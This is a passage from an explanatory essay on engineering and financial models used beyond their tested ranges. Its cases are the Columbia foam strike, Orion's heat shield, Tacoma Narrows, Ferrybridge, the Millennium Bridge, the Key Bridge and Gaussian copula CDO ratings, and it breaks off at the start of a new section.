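p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

The number 0.0195 is a constant fitted to experiments. The other symbols are as follows.

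| Symbol | Meaning | Doubling it multiplies the depth by |
|---|---|---|
| L | Length of the debris | 1.37 |
| d | Diameter of the debris | 1.46 |
| ρₚ | Density of the debris | 1.21 |
| V − V* | Speed at right angles to the surface, minus the speed needed to break the tile's coating | 1.59 |
| Sₜ | Compressive strength of the tile | 0.84 |
| ρₜ | Density of the tile | 0.89 |

The Board set the values from the tests behind Crater beside the ones that the analysts used for Columbia:

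| Input | Tested | Used for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Block size | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches |
| Diameter d | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| L/d | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density of debris | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

Speed, density and the ratio L/d were all inside their ranges, so an engineer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The problem was the size. The terms in L and d combine to L^0.45 × d^0.55. For a 20 by 6 inch projectile compared with the largest tested block, 3 by 1 inch, the ratio of the depths is

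(20/3)^0.45 × (6/1)^0.55 = 2.35 × 2.68 ≈ 6.3

The formula predicts that, at equal speed and density, the large projectile goes 6.3 times as deep as the small one. No test had checked whether this is right.

NASA had not tested larger pieces because, according to the Board, people did not believe that such debris could ever hit the shuttle. But in 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece had come off the same part of the tank, and in 1992 a piece of about 26 by 10 inches had caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme up to then. The last foam tests for Crater, in 1999, still used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches.

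### Why the engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If that was right, hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath during re-entry and burn through it.

The engineers gave two reasons for thinking the real damage would be smaller. In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so they regarded it as conservative. The formula also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer part. Both facts were correct, but nobody had measured how much either one mattered for a block hundreds of times larger than the test pieces.

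A formula can be conservative throughout its tested range and dangerously optimistic beyond it. Suppose a rule predicts a hole 10 mm deep for every inch of projectile diameter, but the true depth is 4 mm times the square of the diameter in inches. At 1 inch, the rule predicts 10 mm and the true depth is 4 mm. At 2 inches, it predicts 20 mm and the true depth is 16 mm. The rule would look conservative in every test up to 2 inches, but at 6 inches it predicts 60 mm and the true depth is 144 mm. The tests do contain a warning, because the rule overestimates the depth by a factor of 2.5 at 1 inch but only 1.25 at 2 inches. Checking whether the safety factor shrinks towards the edge of the tested range can therefore help reveal the problem.

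There was also a physical reason to doubt Crater, because its tests used small pieces fired at single tiles, whereas a block 20 inches long would hit several tiles at once. More detailed simulation codes could handle large objects, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because checking them against measurements takes time. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this block. He did not consult the more experienced analysts in California, from whom Boeing had just transferred the work.

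Crater's alarming output was still unreliable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that the model's precision outside its limits is unknown, so it could have been wrong in either direction. The sensible response was to look at the wing, and the engineers' team asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit. Its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, warned that without them the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible." Managers declined to request the images.

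### From ice to foam on the wing's leading edge

The foam struck the front edge of the wing, not tiles. The edge consisted of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a brittle composite that can withstand about 1,650°C.

Crater did not cover these panels, so the analysts used a similar algorithm. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at RCC. The work was meant to help designers choose the thickness of the panels, and the engineers used ice because they considered it the only realistic threat. For Columbia, the algorithm predicted that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through the panels. One of the possible foam paths the analysts had calculated hit the leading edge at 21 degrees.

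The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and judged that it could hit the panels at up to 21 degrees without penetrating them. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels again.

The argument from density left out the size of the foam. Solid ice weighs about 57 pounds per cubic foot and this foam 2.4, but the ice cylinder was only 2.3 cubic inches and weighed about 0.075 pounds. The foam block weighed 1.67 pounds, 22 times as much. Foam is soft and spreads the force of an impact, so the heavier object would not necessarily do more damage, but density alone could not show which would. According to the Board, the mission's managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind the density comparison.

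Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, after hot gas entered the left wing through a hole in the leading edge.

### Firing foam at a real panel

Nobody had fired a full-size block of foam at a real RCC panel before the accident. Investigators did so afterward at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, using panels from the other shuttles. Graham Warwick reported in Flight International that an early shot, in which a corner of the block hit first, only cracked a panel. On July 7 the team turned the block so that its flat side would hit panel 8 and fired it at 777 feet per second. The foam made a hole 16 inches square. The investigators thought the hole in flight had probably been smaller, but the test hole was within the range of sizes that would have destroyed the wing.

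Someone who had seen just the first of the two shots might have concluded that such a hit would only crack the panels. Neither formula included the block's orientation.

NASA researchers also ran a much simpler experiment, firing foam cylinders of about 3.7 cubic inches at small strips of RCC (Melis, Pereira and colleagues, *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*). They found no damage at 397 feet per second. The strips partly fractured at 555 and 600, and one broke in two at 695. A narrow strip is presumably easier to break than a full panel, so these tests do not prove that small pieces of foam could punch a hole in a wing. But they do show that four small samples and a gas gun could have been used to challenge the belief that foam could not hurt RCC.

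The full-scale test also had a range problem. The foam hit Columbia at an altitude of 20 km, where the air pressure is about a fifteenth of that at sea level, but the Texas gun fired in ordinary air. Melis and colleagues shot small foam cylinders at force sensors at both pressures. The foam broke up differently in thin air, but the force on the target was almost identical, so they concluded that the Texas results would be valid. This was a reasonable check, though it used small cylinders to justify a conclusion about a large block.

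### Artemis I and a test that was too harsh

Challenger launched in colder weather than the earlier flights, and the foam that struck Columbia was larger than the test pieces. Both conditions were more severe than those tested, which is where most people would look for trouble. Milder conditions can also cause problems, as they did in 2022, when the first return of NASA's Orion capsule from the Moon exposed its heat shield to less intense heating than the ground tests had.

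The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs the heat of re-entry. After the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned, engineers found that pieces of the charred layer had broken off in many places.

Orion had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises out of it and then enters again. This extends its range and allows a wider choice of landing sites. NASA later explained that engineers had tested the skip extensively on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced. At the tested rates, the surface of the Avcoat quickly turned into porous char, which let out the gas that forms as the material burns. In flight, the heating eased between the two dips, so char formed more slowly while heat already stored in the shield kept producing gas. Pressure from the trapped gas cracked the outer layer.

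A test can be harsher for one way of failing and easier for another, so engineers are wrong to assume, as they often do, that a part which survives a harsh test will survive a milder one. The assumption held for the heat reaching the cabin, where the temperature stayed comfortable throughout. It failed for gas pressure, because stronger heating also opened the pores that let the gas out, which made the more severe test easier to survive.

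The evidence for this explanation is good. NASA improved its test facility until it could reproduce the heating measured in flight, and the Avcoat then cracked on the ground. Some parts of the Artemis I shield were porous from the start, and none of those cracked. An independent review team agreed with the finding.

In May 2024, NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering both a modified shield and a different re-entry path. By then the Artemis II shield was already on its capsule. Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026) says a new one would have meant a delay of 18 months or more. NASA kept the shield and shortened the distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, so that the Avcoat would spend less time in the conditions that had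 cracked it. Accounts differ on whether any skip remained. Estado de Minas describes a smaller one, while OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) cites a conference paper by NASA engineers that says the capsule flew without a skip entry.

Artemis II brought four astronauts back from the Moon on April 10, 2026. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that char loss was much reduced and consistent with ground tests done since Artemis I. OKDIARIO gives a later count of nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. This is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted after the event, because NASA had predicted the improvement. The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026) notes that preflight analysis had shown that a shorter path would avoid the troublesome heating.

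The result applies to that shield on that kind of path and does not show that it would survive a long skip. The next shields use more porous Avcoat, so it is again uncertain whether they will fly within the tested range. Artemis III is due to fly in 2027 in low Earth orbit. A capsule returns from there at roughly 7.8 km per second, compared with 11 km per second from the Moon, and carries about half as much energy per kilogram. On the current schedule, the new material will first return from the Moon on Artemis IV, planned for 2028. Until then, the evidence for how it performs at that speed will come from ground tests.

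### Listing the inputs

The Board's table for Crater, which listed each input beside its tested range, was a few lines long, and anyone with the test reports could have written it before the accident. A reviewer can ask for the same table for any model. Inputs below the tested range matter as much as inputs above it, as the Artemis I heat shield showed.

The list should include conditions that the formula leaves out, such as which side of the block hits first or how many tiles it covers. Combinations of conditions also need checking. If one set of tests used large debris at low speed and another used small debris at high speed, nobody has tested large debris at high speed, even though size and speed each appear to be covered.

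When a value lies outside its tested range, the reviewer should treat any claim that the model is conservative as unproved. The claim might still be right, but it needs new tests, or physics that applies at the new value, to show which way the error goes and how large it could be. Without that evidence, the people responsible can test at the real conditions, as the investigators did with the foam, or change the operation to stay within the range, as NASA did for Artemis II. Thiokol's engineers had asked for such a change in January 1986, which would have meant waiting for a warmer day.

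## Is a load or motion missing from the analysis? Bridges and cooling towers

A table of inputs and tested ranges would have exposed the problem with Crater, but such a table can only include inputs that someone has thought of. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State correctly calculated the steady push of the wind but did not include twisting of the deck in their analysis, and the bridge fell four months after it opened.

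Engineers also missed a load or a motion at a group of cooling towers in Yorkshire, a London footbridge and a highway bridge in Baltimore. In some of these cases, nobody had yet worked out the mechanism. In others, it was already described in the engineering literature, but the design code did not require engineers to check for it.

### The twisting deck at Tacoma Narrows

The designers had checked the bridge against the steady sideways push of winds over 100 mph. On November 7, 1940, the bridge collapsed in a wind of about 42 mph. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the steady push that morning was less than a fifth of what the bridge could withstand.

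*The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) describes the bridge's last hours. The deck had been moving up and down in the wind for months. Shortly after 10 a.m., Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor studying the motion, saw it suddenly change to twisting, which he timed at 12 cycles a minute. About an hour later a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and most of the rest of the centre span soon followed. The bridge's survival of months of vertical motion was not evidence that it could survive twisting.

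Engineers call this kind of twisting torsional flutter. The wind was steady enough, but the deck's own movement turned it into a force that kept pushing at the right moment:

1. A small disturbance tilts the deck, so that one edge is higher than the other.
2. The air can't follow the blunt upwind edge. It separates and rolls up into a large vortex above or below the deck, where the pressure drops.
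3. The vortex drifts across the deck as the deck twists back. Over a full cycle, its suction helps the twist more than it opposes it, so the deck gains energy from the wind.
4. A larger twist makes a stronger vortex, which adds more energy in the next cycle.

Friction in the structure removes energy at the same time. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces the contest between the two to one equation for the angle of twist θ:

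θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b is the structure's damping, a is the effect of the wind, which depends on wind speed, and ω sets the frequency. The size of the twist is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2), so any twist dies away while a is smaller than b and grows exponentially once a exceeds b. If a exceeds b by 0.02 per second, the twist doubles about every 69 seconds, or 14 cycles, and is about 20 times as large after five minutes. Other effects eventually slow the growth, but the deck at Tacoma Narrows still broke.

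In 1991, the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected many physics textbooks' explanation of the collapse as simple resonance. In those textbooks, the wind pushes the bridge at its natural frequency, like someone pushing a child on a swing. A blunt object in a steady wind sheds vortices at a regular rate, but for a deck 8 feet deep in a 42 mph wind that rate is roughly one a second, and the deck was twisting once every five seconds. Olson and colleagues explain that resonance would also peak at a particular wind speed, whereas the amplification that Billah and Scanlan described keeps increasing as the wind speeds up.

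Resonance and flutter call for different checks. If the problem were resonance, a designer could look for the one wind speed that makes the bridge resonate, and higher winds would be less dangerous. With flutter, every wind above a critical speed is dangerous, so the designer has to raise that speed beyond any wind the bridge is likely to meet. Modern designers do this with stiffer decks and more damping, and sometimes with a slot along the middle of the deck to even out the pressure.

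### Gusts and neighbours at Ferrybridge

On November 1, 1965, three of the eight new cooling towers at Ferrybridge C power station in Yorkshire collapsed in a gale, all within an hour. Each was a concrete shell 375 feet high and only 5 inches thick. According to *Ferrybridge C Power Station* in Grace's Guide, the wind was 85 mph and the towers should have withstood stronger wind, but the designers had used wind speeds averaged over one minute.

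An average wind speed doesn't show gusts, and a gust of a few seconds is long enough to load a thin shell fully. Suppose the wind averages 60 mph over a minute and reaches 80 mph for five seconds. The pressure in the gust is (80/60)², or about 1.8, times the pressure calculated from the average.

The way a cooling tower carries wind made this error worse. Wind tends to tip the tower over, which lifts its upwind side, while the weight of the concrete holds that side down. The vertical steel in the shell carries only the difference. Suppose the weight holds the upwind side down with 100 units of force and the design wind lifts it with 120, so the steel carries 20. A wind 10% faster lifts with about 145 units, so the steel has to carry 45, more than twice as much.

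The designers had also taken the pattern of wind pressure from tests on a tower standing alone. At Ferrybridge the towers stood in two rows of four. Wind that passed between the front towers sped up and became more turbulent before it hit the towers behind. All three towers that fell were in the back row, according to a government statement to Parliament two weeks later (Hansard, 1965). If position had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 7%. That suggests position mattered, but three collapses in one storm are not enough to determine how much of the extra load came from the neighbouring towers and how much from the gusts.

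A wind tunnel can separate the two. *Wind Loading on Cooling Towers* (1980) describes a technique that puts flexible model towers into a model of the whole site and reproduces the fluctuations of natural wind. The technique predicted failure at wind speeds that agreed well with the evidence from real towers.

The government began checking other sites before such a method was available. By November 1966, according to Hansard (1966), engineers were examining every tower at least 250 feet high, at about 31 power stations. The stations restricted work near the towers when the wind reached 65 mph, or in some cases 50 mph.

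### How walkers moved the Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* gives a peak of about 2,000 people on the bridge. It swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance, and it closed two days later.

People push sideways as they walk, alternating left and right in a cycle of about one second. This push is about a tenth as strong as the vertical one. Designers had paid much more attention to bouncing than to swaying, and they assumed that the sideways pushes of a crowd walking out of step would roughly cancel.

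The bridge's engineers, Arup, sent crowds of walkers back onto it and measured the movement. They found a simple relationship, which Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* gives as

F = k × V

where V is the sideways speed of the deck and F is the average sideways force from one walker, acting in the direction in which the deck is already moving. The tests put k at about 300 newton-seconds per metre for sideways frequencies between roughly 0.5 and 1 Hz. The force is therefore the opposite of friction, which pushes against the motion. Each extra walker cancels some of the bridge's damping, and at a critical number of walkers none is left.

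For people spread evenly along a span, the critical number is

N = 8π × ζ × f × M / k

where ζ is the damping ratio, f the frequency of the sway and M the modal mass. The damping ratio compares the damping with the amount that would just stop the bridge from swinging back past its resting position. The modal mass is smaller than the total mass because the middle of the span moves much more than the ends. For a simple sideways bow, it is half the mass of the span.

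The centre span is 144 m long and sways at about 0.5 Hz. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) put the measured damping at about 1% of critical. Taking the structure at roughly 2 tonnes per metre, the modal mass is about 144,000 kg, and

N = 8π × 0.01 × 0.5 × 144,000 / 300 ≈ 60

Sixty people is a small crowd for a bridge in central London. If 2,000 people were spread evenly over the bridge's full length of 333 m, about 865 would be on the centre span. By the same formula, the span would need a damping ratio of about 14% to stay stable under that many. The mass used here is an estimate, but no plausible change to it would have made 1% damping enough. Arup decided to add dampers that would give 15 to 20% for the sideways motions, according to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*.

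### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup's first explanation, in June 2000, was that people had synchronised their steps with the moving deck. In this account, a slight sway makes some walkers match their pace to it, their pushes add up, and the stronger sway brings more people into step. The explanation became a standard example of how separate rhythms can synchronise, and *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still gives it as the cause.

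Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that the sway can start while everyone is walking at their own pace. When two people walk side by side as mirror images, each with one foot on the deck and that leg slanting outwards or inwards, their sideways pushes are equal and opposite. If the deck shifts left under them, one leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other slants more and pushes sideways harder. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the net push is to the left, in the direction of the deck's movement.

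Their critical number of walkers is the bridge's own damping coefficient divided by the average damping that each walker cancels, which is the same balance as in Arup's formula. They tested it in simulations of three models of walking, and the loss of damping was the trigger in all three, including one with a strong tendency to synchronise.

The evidence from real bridges also favours them. The famous video of the opening day shows people's heads and upper bodies swaying together, but this does not establish that their feet were landing together. In the most definitive study of a swaying bridge that Belykh and colleagues found, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded a crowd setting off two sideways motions at once, neither at the average walking frequency, which is hard to explain by synchronisation. People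 may still fall into step once a deck is moving, and in the simulations this could make the sway stronger or weaker.

Arup's first explanation was probably wrong, but its repair worked because the formula was based on the measured force and did not depend on why people produced it. The explanation matters more when designing another bridge, because a designer who believes in synchronisation might consider a footbridge safe if its frequency is far from the normal walking rhythm. Clifton shows that this can be a mistake. The formula has limits too, because k was measured on one bridge between 0.5 and 1 Hz and may be different at 0.2 Hz.

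### Ships that outgrew the Key Bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge carried a highway across the entrance to Baltimore's harbour. Early on March 26, 2024, the containership Dali lost power because of a loose wire, drifted off course and hit Pier 17, one of the two main supports. The central spans fell, and six construction workers died.

The 1969 code used to design the bridge did not mention ship collisions. The designers still protected the main piers with fenders of timber and hollow concrete boxes that would crush on impact, and four dolphins, free-standing concrete-filled cylinders meant to stop or deflect a ship. In 1980, three years after the bridge opened, the containership Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit the same pier. The impact destroyed the fender but did only minor damage to the pier. The owner rebuilt the fender to the original design.

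That accident was reassuring only about ships the size of the Blue Nagoya, which was 390 feet long and weighed about a tenth as much as the Dali. At equal speed, the Dali would have about ten times the energy. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the largest containerships of 1977 were about 700 feet long. The Dali, at 984 feet, passed the dolphins without touching them and hit the pier with more than four times the force the pier could resist.

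Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023, and rated its pier protection as in place and functioning properly. These routine inspections checked for deterioration and did not consider that ships had grown larger. A harbour safety committee, whose members included the bridge's owner, had discussed the danger of larger ships since at least 2006, but the discussions led to no action.

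A method for calculating the risk had existed since 1991, when the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published it. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) sets out the formula for the annual frequency of collapse:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of ships a year, sorted by type, size and loading |
| PA | Probability that a ship goes off course |
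| PG | Probability that an off-course ship hits the pier |
| PC | Probability that the bridge collapses if hit |
| PF | Reduction for islands, dolphins or land that would block the ship |

The engineer calculates AF for each pier and class of ship, then adds up the results. Suppose 2,000 ships pass each year, one in 10,000 goes off course, 5% of those hit the pier, and 10% of the hits bring the bridge down. With no protection, AF is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one collapse in 1,000 years. If larger ships raise the last probability to 30%, the figure becomes one in about 330 years, even though the bridge hasn't changed. AASHTO therefore tells engineers to allow for growth in the number and size of ships over the bridge's life.

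AASHTO's limit on the annual frequency of collapse is 0.0001 for critical bridges, including the Key Bridge, and 0.001 for typical ones. Using recent traffic, NTSB calculated 0.002921 for the Key Bridge, which is almost 30 times the limit and equal to one collapse in about 340 years. Piers 17 and 18 accounted for 98% of that frequency. For outbound ships striking Pier 17, as happened in the accident, the annual frequency was 0.000743. With 1,873 outbound passages in 2023, that is about one collapse in 2.5 million passages. Nobody could have noticed a risk that small by watching ships pass, so someone needed to calculate it.

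The collapse doesn't prove that the figure of one in 340 years was right, since it could also have happened if the true rate were lower. But the calculated rate would have to be 30 times too high for the bridge to have met the limit.

Neither AASHTO nor the federal government could require owners to assess bridges designed before 1991, and the Maryland Transportation Authority had not assessed the Key Bridge, which it owned. NTSB searched for similar bridges, built before 1996 with piers in the water, at least 80 feet of clearance and more than a minimal number of large ships passing each year. It found 72, of which only four had a recent assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The other 68 belonged to 30 owners and included the Golden Gate and Brooklyn bridges.

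The owners then began to calculate. NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4* gives the position on November 25, 2025:

| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Above the AASHTO limit | 14 |
| Below the limit | 22 |
| Still calculating | 32 |

The Brooklyn Bridge was below the limit, but both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, Maryland's other large crossing, were above it. More than a third of the 36 bridges with results exceeded the limit, which had been in print for 34 years. These results come from the owners, and NTSB did not check them. The 36 bridges may also not be typical of the rest.

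### What engineers could have known

Flutter was the least known of the four mechanisms. Aircraft engineers had studied it in wings, and wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854. But nobody had a theory for predicting the critical wind speed of a deck with blunt, solid sides, so the designers could not have calculated it. They could have tested a model in a wind tunnel. Farquharson was doing this at the University of Washington when the bridge fell, but he had started too late to influence the design.

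Gusts were common knowledge, and so was the way wind speeds up between buildings. Engineers had been using wind-tunnel tests to develop cooling towers for nearly ten years before Ferrybridge, though none of the tests had covered towers of this size. Natural gusts were still difficult to reproduce in a tunnel in the early 1960s, but it would not have been difficult to test eight model towers in the planned layout. That would at least have shown whether the back row was worse off than a tower on its own.

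Similar motion had been reported on other footbridges before the Millennium Bridge opened, although Tony Fitzpatrick of Arup described its sway as a previously unrecognised phenomenon. A list by Belykh and colleagues starts with a 1972 report of a German footbridge that responded strongly to 300 to 400 walkers, and includes a Japanese bridge reported in 1993. The theory was incomplete, and four days after the opening the physicist Brian Josephson disputed the idea that people had walked in step. But a designer who knew of either earlier bridge could have sent a few hundred people across the new one before it opened, as Arup did afterwards.

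Assessing the Key Bridge's risk from ships required no new science. A ship had brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, killing 35 people, and that accident led to the AASHTO method. To use it, the Maryland authority needed only traffic records, drawings of the piers and an engineer. A remedy was also available, though expensive. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge studied its own risk in 2019 and chose to install eight dolphins, each 80 feet across, for about $90 million to $100 million.

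A reviewer who checks only whether a design meets the code will miss all four. For known mechanisms, the reviewer can ask what has damaged similar structures anywhere in the world and whether the code covers each cause. The best chance of finding an unknown mechanism is to test the whole system in realistic conditions, with neighbouring structures in place and people on it, and to investigate any movement that the calculations did not predict, even if it seems harmless.

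## Can a correlation estimate carry the result? Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

Unlike the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, who left twisting out of their analysis, the people who built and rated mortgage securities before 2007 did include the danger that later ruined the securities, that many borrowers might stop paying at the same time. They represented it with a correlation, a number for how strongly defaults tend to happen together. Hundreds of billions of dollars of top-rated securities were safe only if that number and the default rates used with it were about right.

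### Safe slices from risky loans

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that an arranger cuts into slices, called tranches, and sells to investors. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and each tranche above it loses money only after the losses have wiped out every tranche below it.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show how a senior slice's risk depends on correlation, using two $1 bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The arranger sells two $1 slices, and the senior one fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, so the senior slice is no safer than either bond. Similarly, a second emergency generator gives no protection against a fuel failure if it shares the first one's supply.

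Rating agencies graded the slices on the scale they used for company bonds, from AAA downwards, and many investors could buy only highly rated securities. Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave a slice AAA if its chance of default over ten years was at most 0.36% (Wojtowicz, 2012, *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*). About 60% of structured products worldwide had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

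### The formula for a large pool

To calculate the chance of many defaults at once, agencies and banks used the one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each borrower a score V for financial health:

V = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × X

Y is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and X is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared factor matters. A borrower defaults if V falls below a threshold that makes the probability of default p. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

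In a very large pool the borrowers' own luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on Y:

share = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, about 2.5% of the loans default in an average economy (Y = 0) and 26% in a very bad one (Y = −2). With ρ = 0.1, the figures are 4.1% and 14%. A higher correlation therefore lowers defaults in an average economy and raises them in a very bad one, while the long-run average stays at 5%.

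Rearranging the equation gives the probability that more than a share x of the loans default:

P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

Suppose that defaulted loans repay nothing, and that the top slice starts to lose money when more than 20% of the loans default. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842) / 0.316 = −2.68, and Φ(−2.68) is about 0.4%. Other inputs give very different answers:

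| Default rate p | Chance of loss with ρ = 0.1 | Chance of loss with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.6% |

The first figure is close to S&P's limit for AAA. On Fitch's similar ten-year scale, 4.3% falls between BBB and BBB−, the two lowest investment-grade ratings, and 14.6% is junk. The loans and the slices are the same in all four cases.

### Why the bell curve separates disasters

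The Gaussian copula also contains an assumption about extreme events that changing ρ does not remove. Its tail dependence is zero whenever ρ is below 1, which means that the chance of one borrower having an extremely bad outcome, given that another has, approaches zero as the outcomes become more extreme.

In a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ = 0.3, if one borrower has a 1-in-20 bad outcome, the other has a 14% chance of one at least as bad. For a 1-in-1,000 outcome, the chance is only 1.5%, so the worst outcomes rarely hit both borrowers. In a copula built on the t distribution, which has fatter tails, the chance levels off at about 16% as the outcome gets rarer, given the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting for how fat the tails are).

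Mortgages probably resemble the second model more. In a town whose one large employer is a factory, illness and divorce affect households separately. But if the factory closes, many households lose their income in the same month and their homes all lose value.

### CDOs made of other CDOs

Many CDOs held slices of earlier securities instead of loans. A CDO made of slices from other CDOs is called a CDO-squared, and a CDO made of slices of mortgage securities has the same structure.

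Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. They cut each pool into three slices. The middle one, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool, just reached investment grade. They put the 40 middle slices into a new CDO and cut it the same way, and its middle slice earned AAA. Then they changed the inputs:

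| Input changed | Top slice of an original CDO | Middle slice of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default chance 10% | A range | Below the rating scale |
| Correlation 0.40 instead of 0.20 | A range | B range |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB range | C |

An error in the default rate too small to push the bonds themselves out of the BB range was enough to take an AAA security down to the BBB range. (Their correlation setting is on a different scale from ρ. The baseline results fit a ρ of about 0.04.)

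The simulation also understated the risk of the CDO-squared, because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. Suppose a CDO holds many mortgage slices, each with a 4.3% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than half of them fail. An analyst who treats the slices like ordinary bonds with ρ = 0.3 calculates a 0.09% chance of loss, well within the AAA range. But each slice comes from a pool so large that individual borrowers' luck averages out. If the pools are alike and all depend on one national housing market, a slump that makes one slice fail makes them all fail. The top slice then has a 4.3% chance of loss, about 50 times the analyst's figure.

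The agencies made roughly this mistake. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, found that at all three main agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities and another used those ratings to analyse the CDO largely as if it held company debt. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on CDOs of mortgage and similar securities at $290 billion, the largest category in its total of $1.4 trillion.

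### Where the correlations came from

S&P released its Gaussian copula software in November 2001. According to MacKenzie, it set the correlation at 0.3 for companies in the same industry and zero for companies in different industries, and allowed for recessions by raising the default rates. S&P had tried to estimate the correlations from past defaults but had too few cases. It chose 0.3 partly because that figure gave ratings similar to those from its older method. Moody's based its correlations on either the judgment of experienced staff or patterns in its own past rating changes. These figures described companies, and none measured how American mortgages behave in a housing slump.

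The journalist Salmon (2009), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, writes instead that users of the formula took correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a default. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared. MacKenzie's account is more convincing for the agencies because it rests on interviews and the agencies' own documents. MacKenzie also notes that swaps on mortgage securities got standard terms only in 2005, so they had little price history to use. But Salmon is right that the data covered a period of rising house prices.

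Rising house prices hide the correlation between mortgage defaults. A borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan, so defaults are few and mostly due to individual bad luck. When prices fall below what borrowers owe, selling no longer covers the loan, and a nationwide fall puts borrowers everywhere in that position at once. Lending to subprime borrowers, those with poor credit, was also too new to have been through such a fall on any significant scale. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

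Records of millions of loans don't solve this problem, because all the loans in a given year share one value of Y. Suppose each year's loans form a separate pool with p = 5%. If ρ is 0.3, there is a 64% chance that the default rate stays at or below 20% in all ten years of a decade. If ρ is 0.1, the chance is 96%. Ten such years are therefore weak evidence for the lower figure. The variation between ordinary years adds some information, but only if the same ρ applies in a slump.

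### From AAA to junk

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the slices it had rated in CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, and 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA slices of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk. Benmelech counts more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities across structured finance in 2007 and 2008 in *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

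None of these figures can be compared directly with the 0.36% that S&P allowed for defaults, because a downgrade is a revised opinion about future losses, not a failure to pay. They do show how wrong the agencies thought they had been. On Fitch's scale, the ten-year chance of default is 0.19% for AAA and 10.18% for the best grade of junk, so a downgrade from one to the other multiplies the estimate by more than 50.

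Investors were just as pessimistic. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007, the kind these CDOs held, had fallen from about 98 cents on the dollar to roughly 5.

### A product that increased its bets after losses

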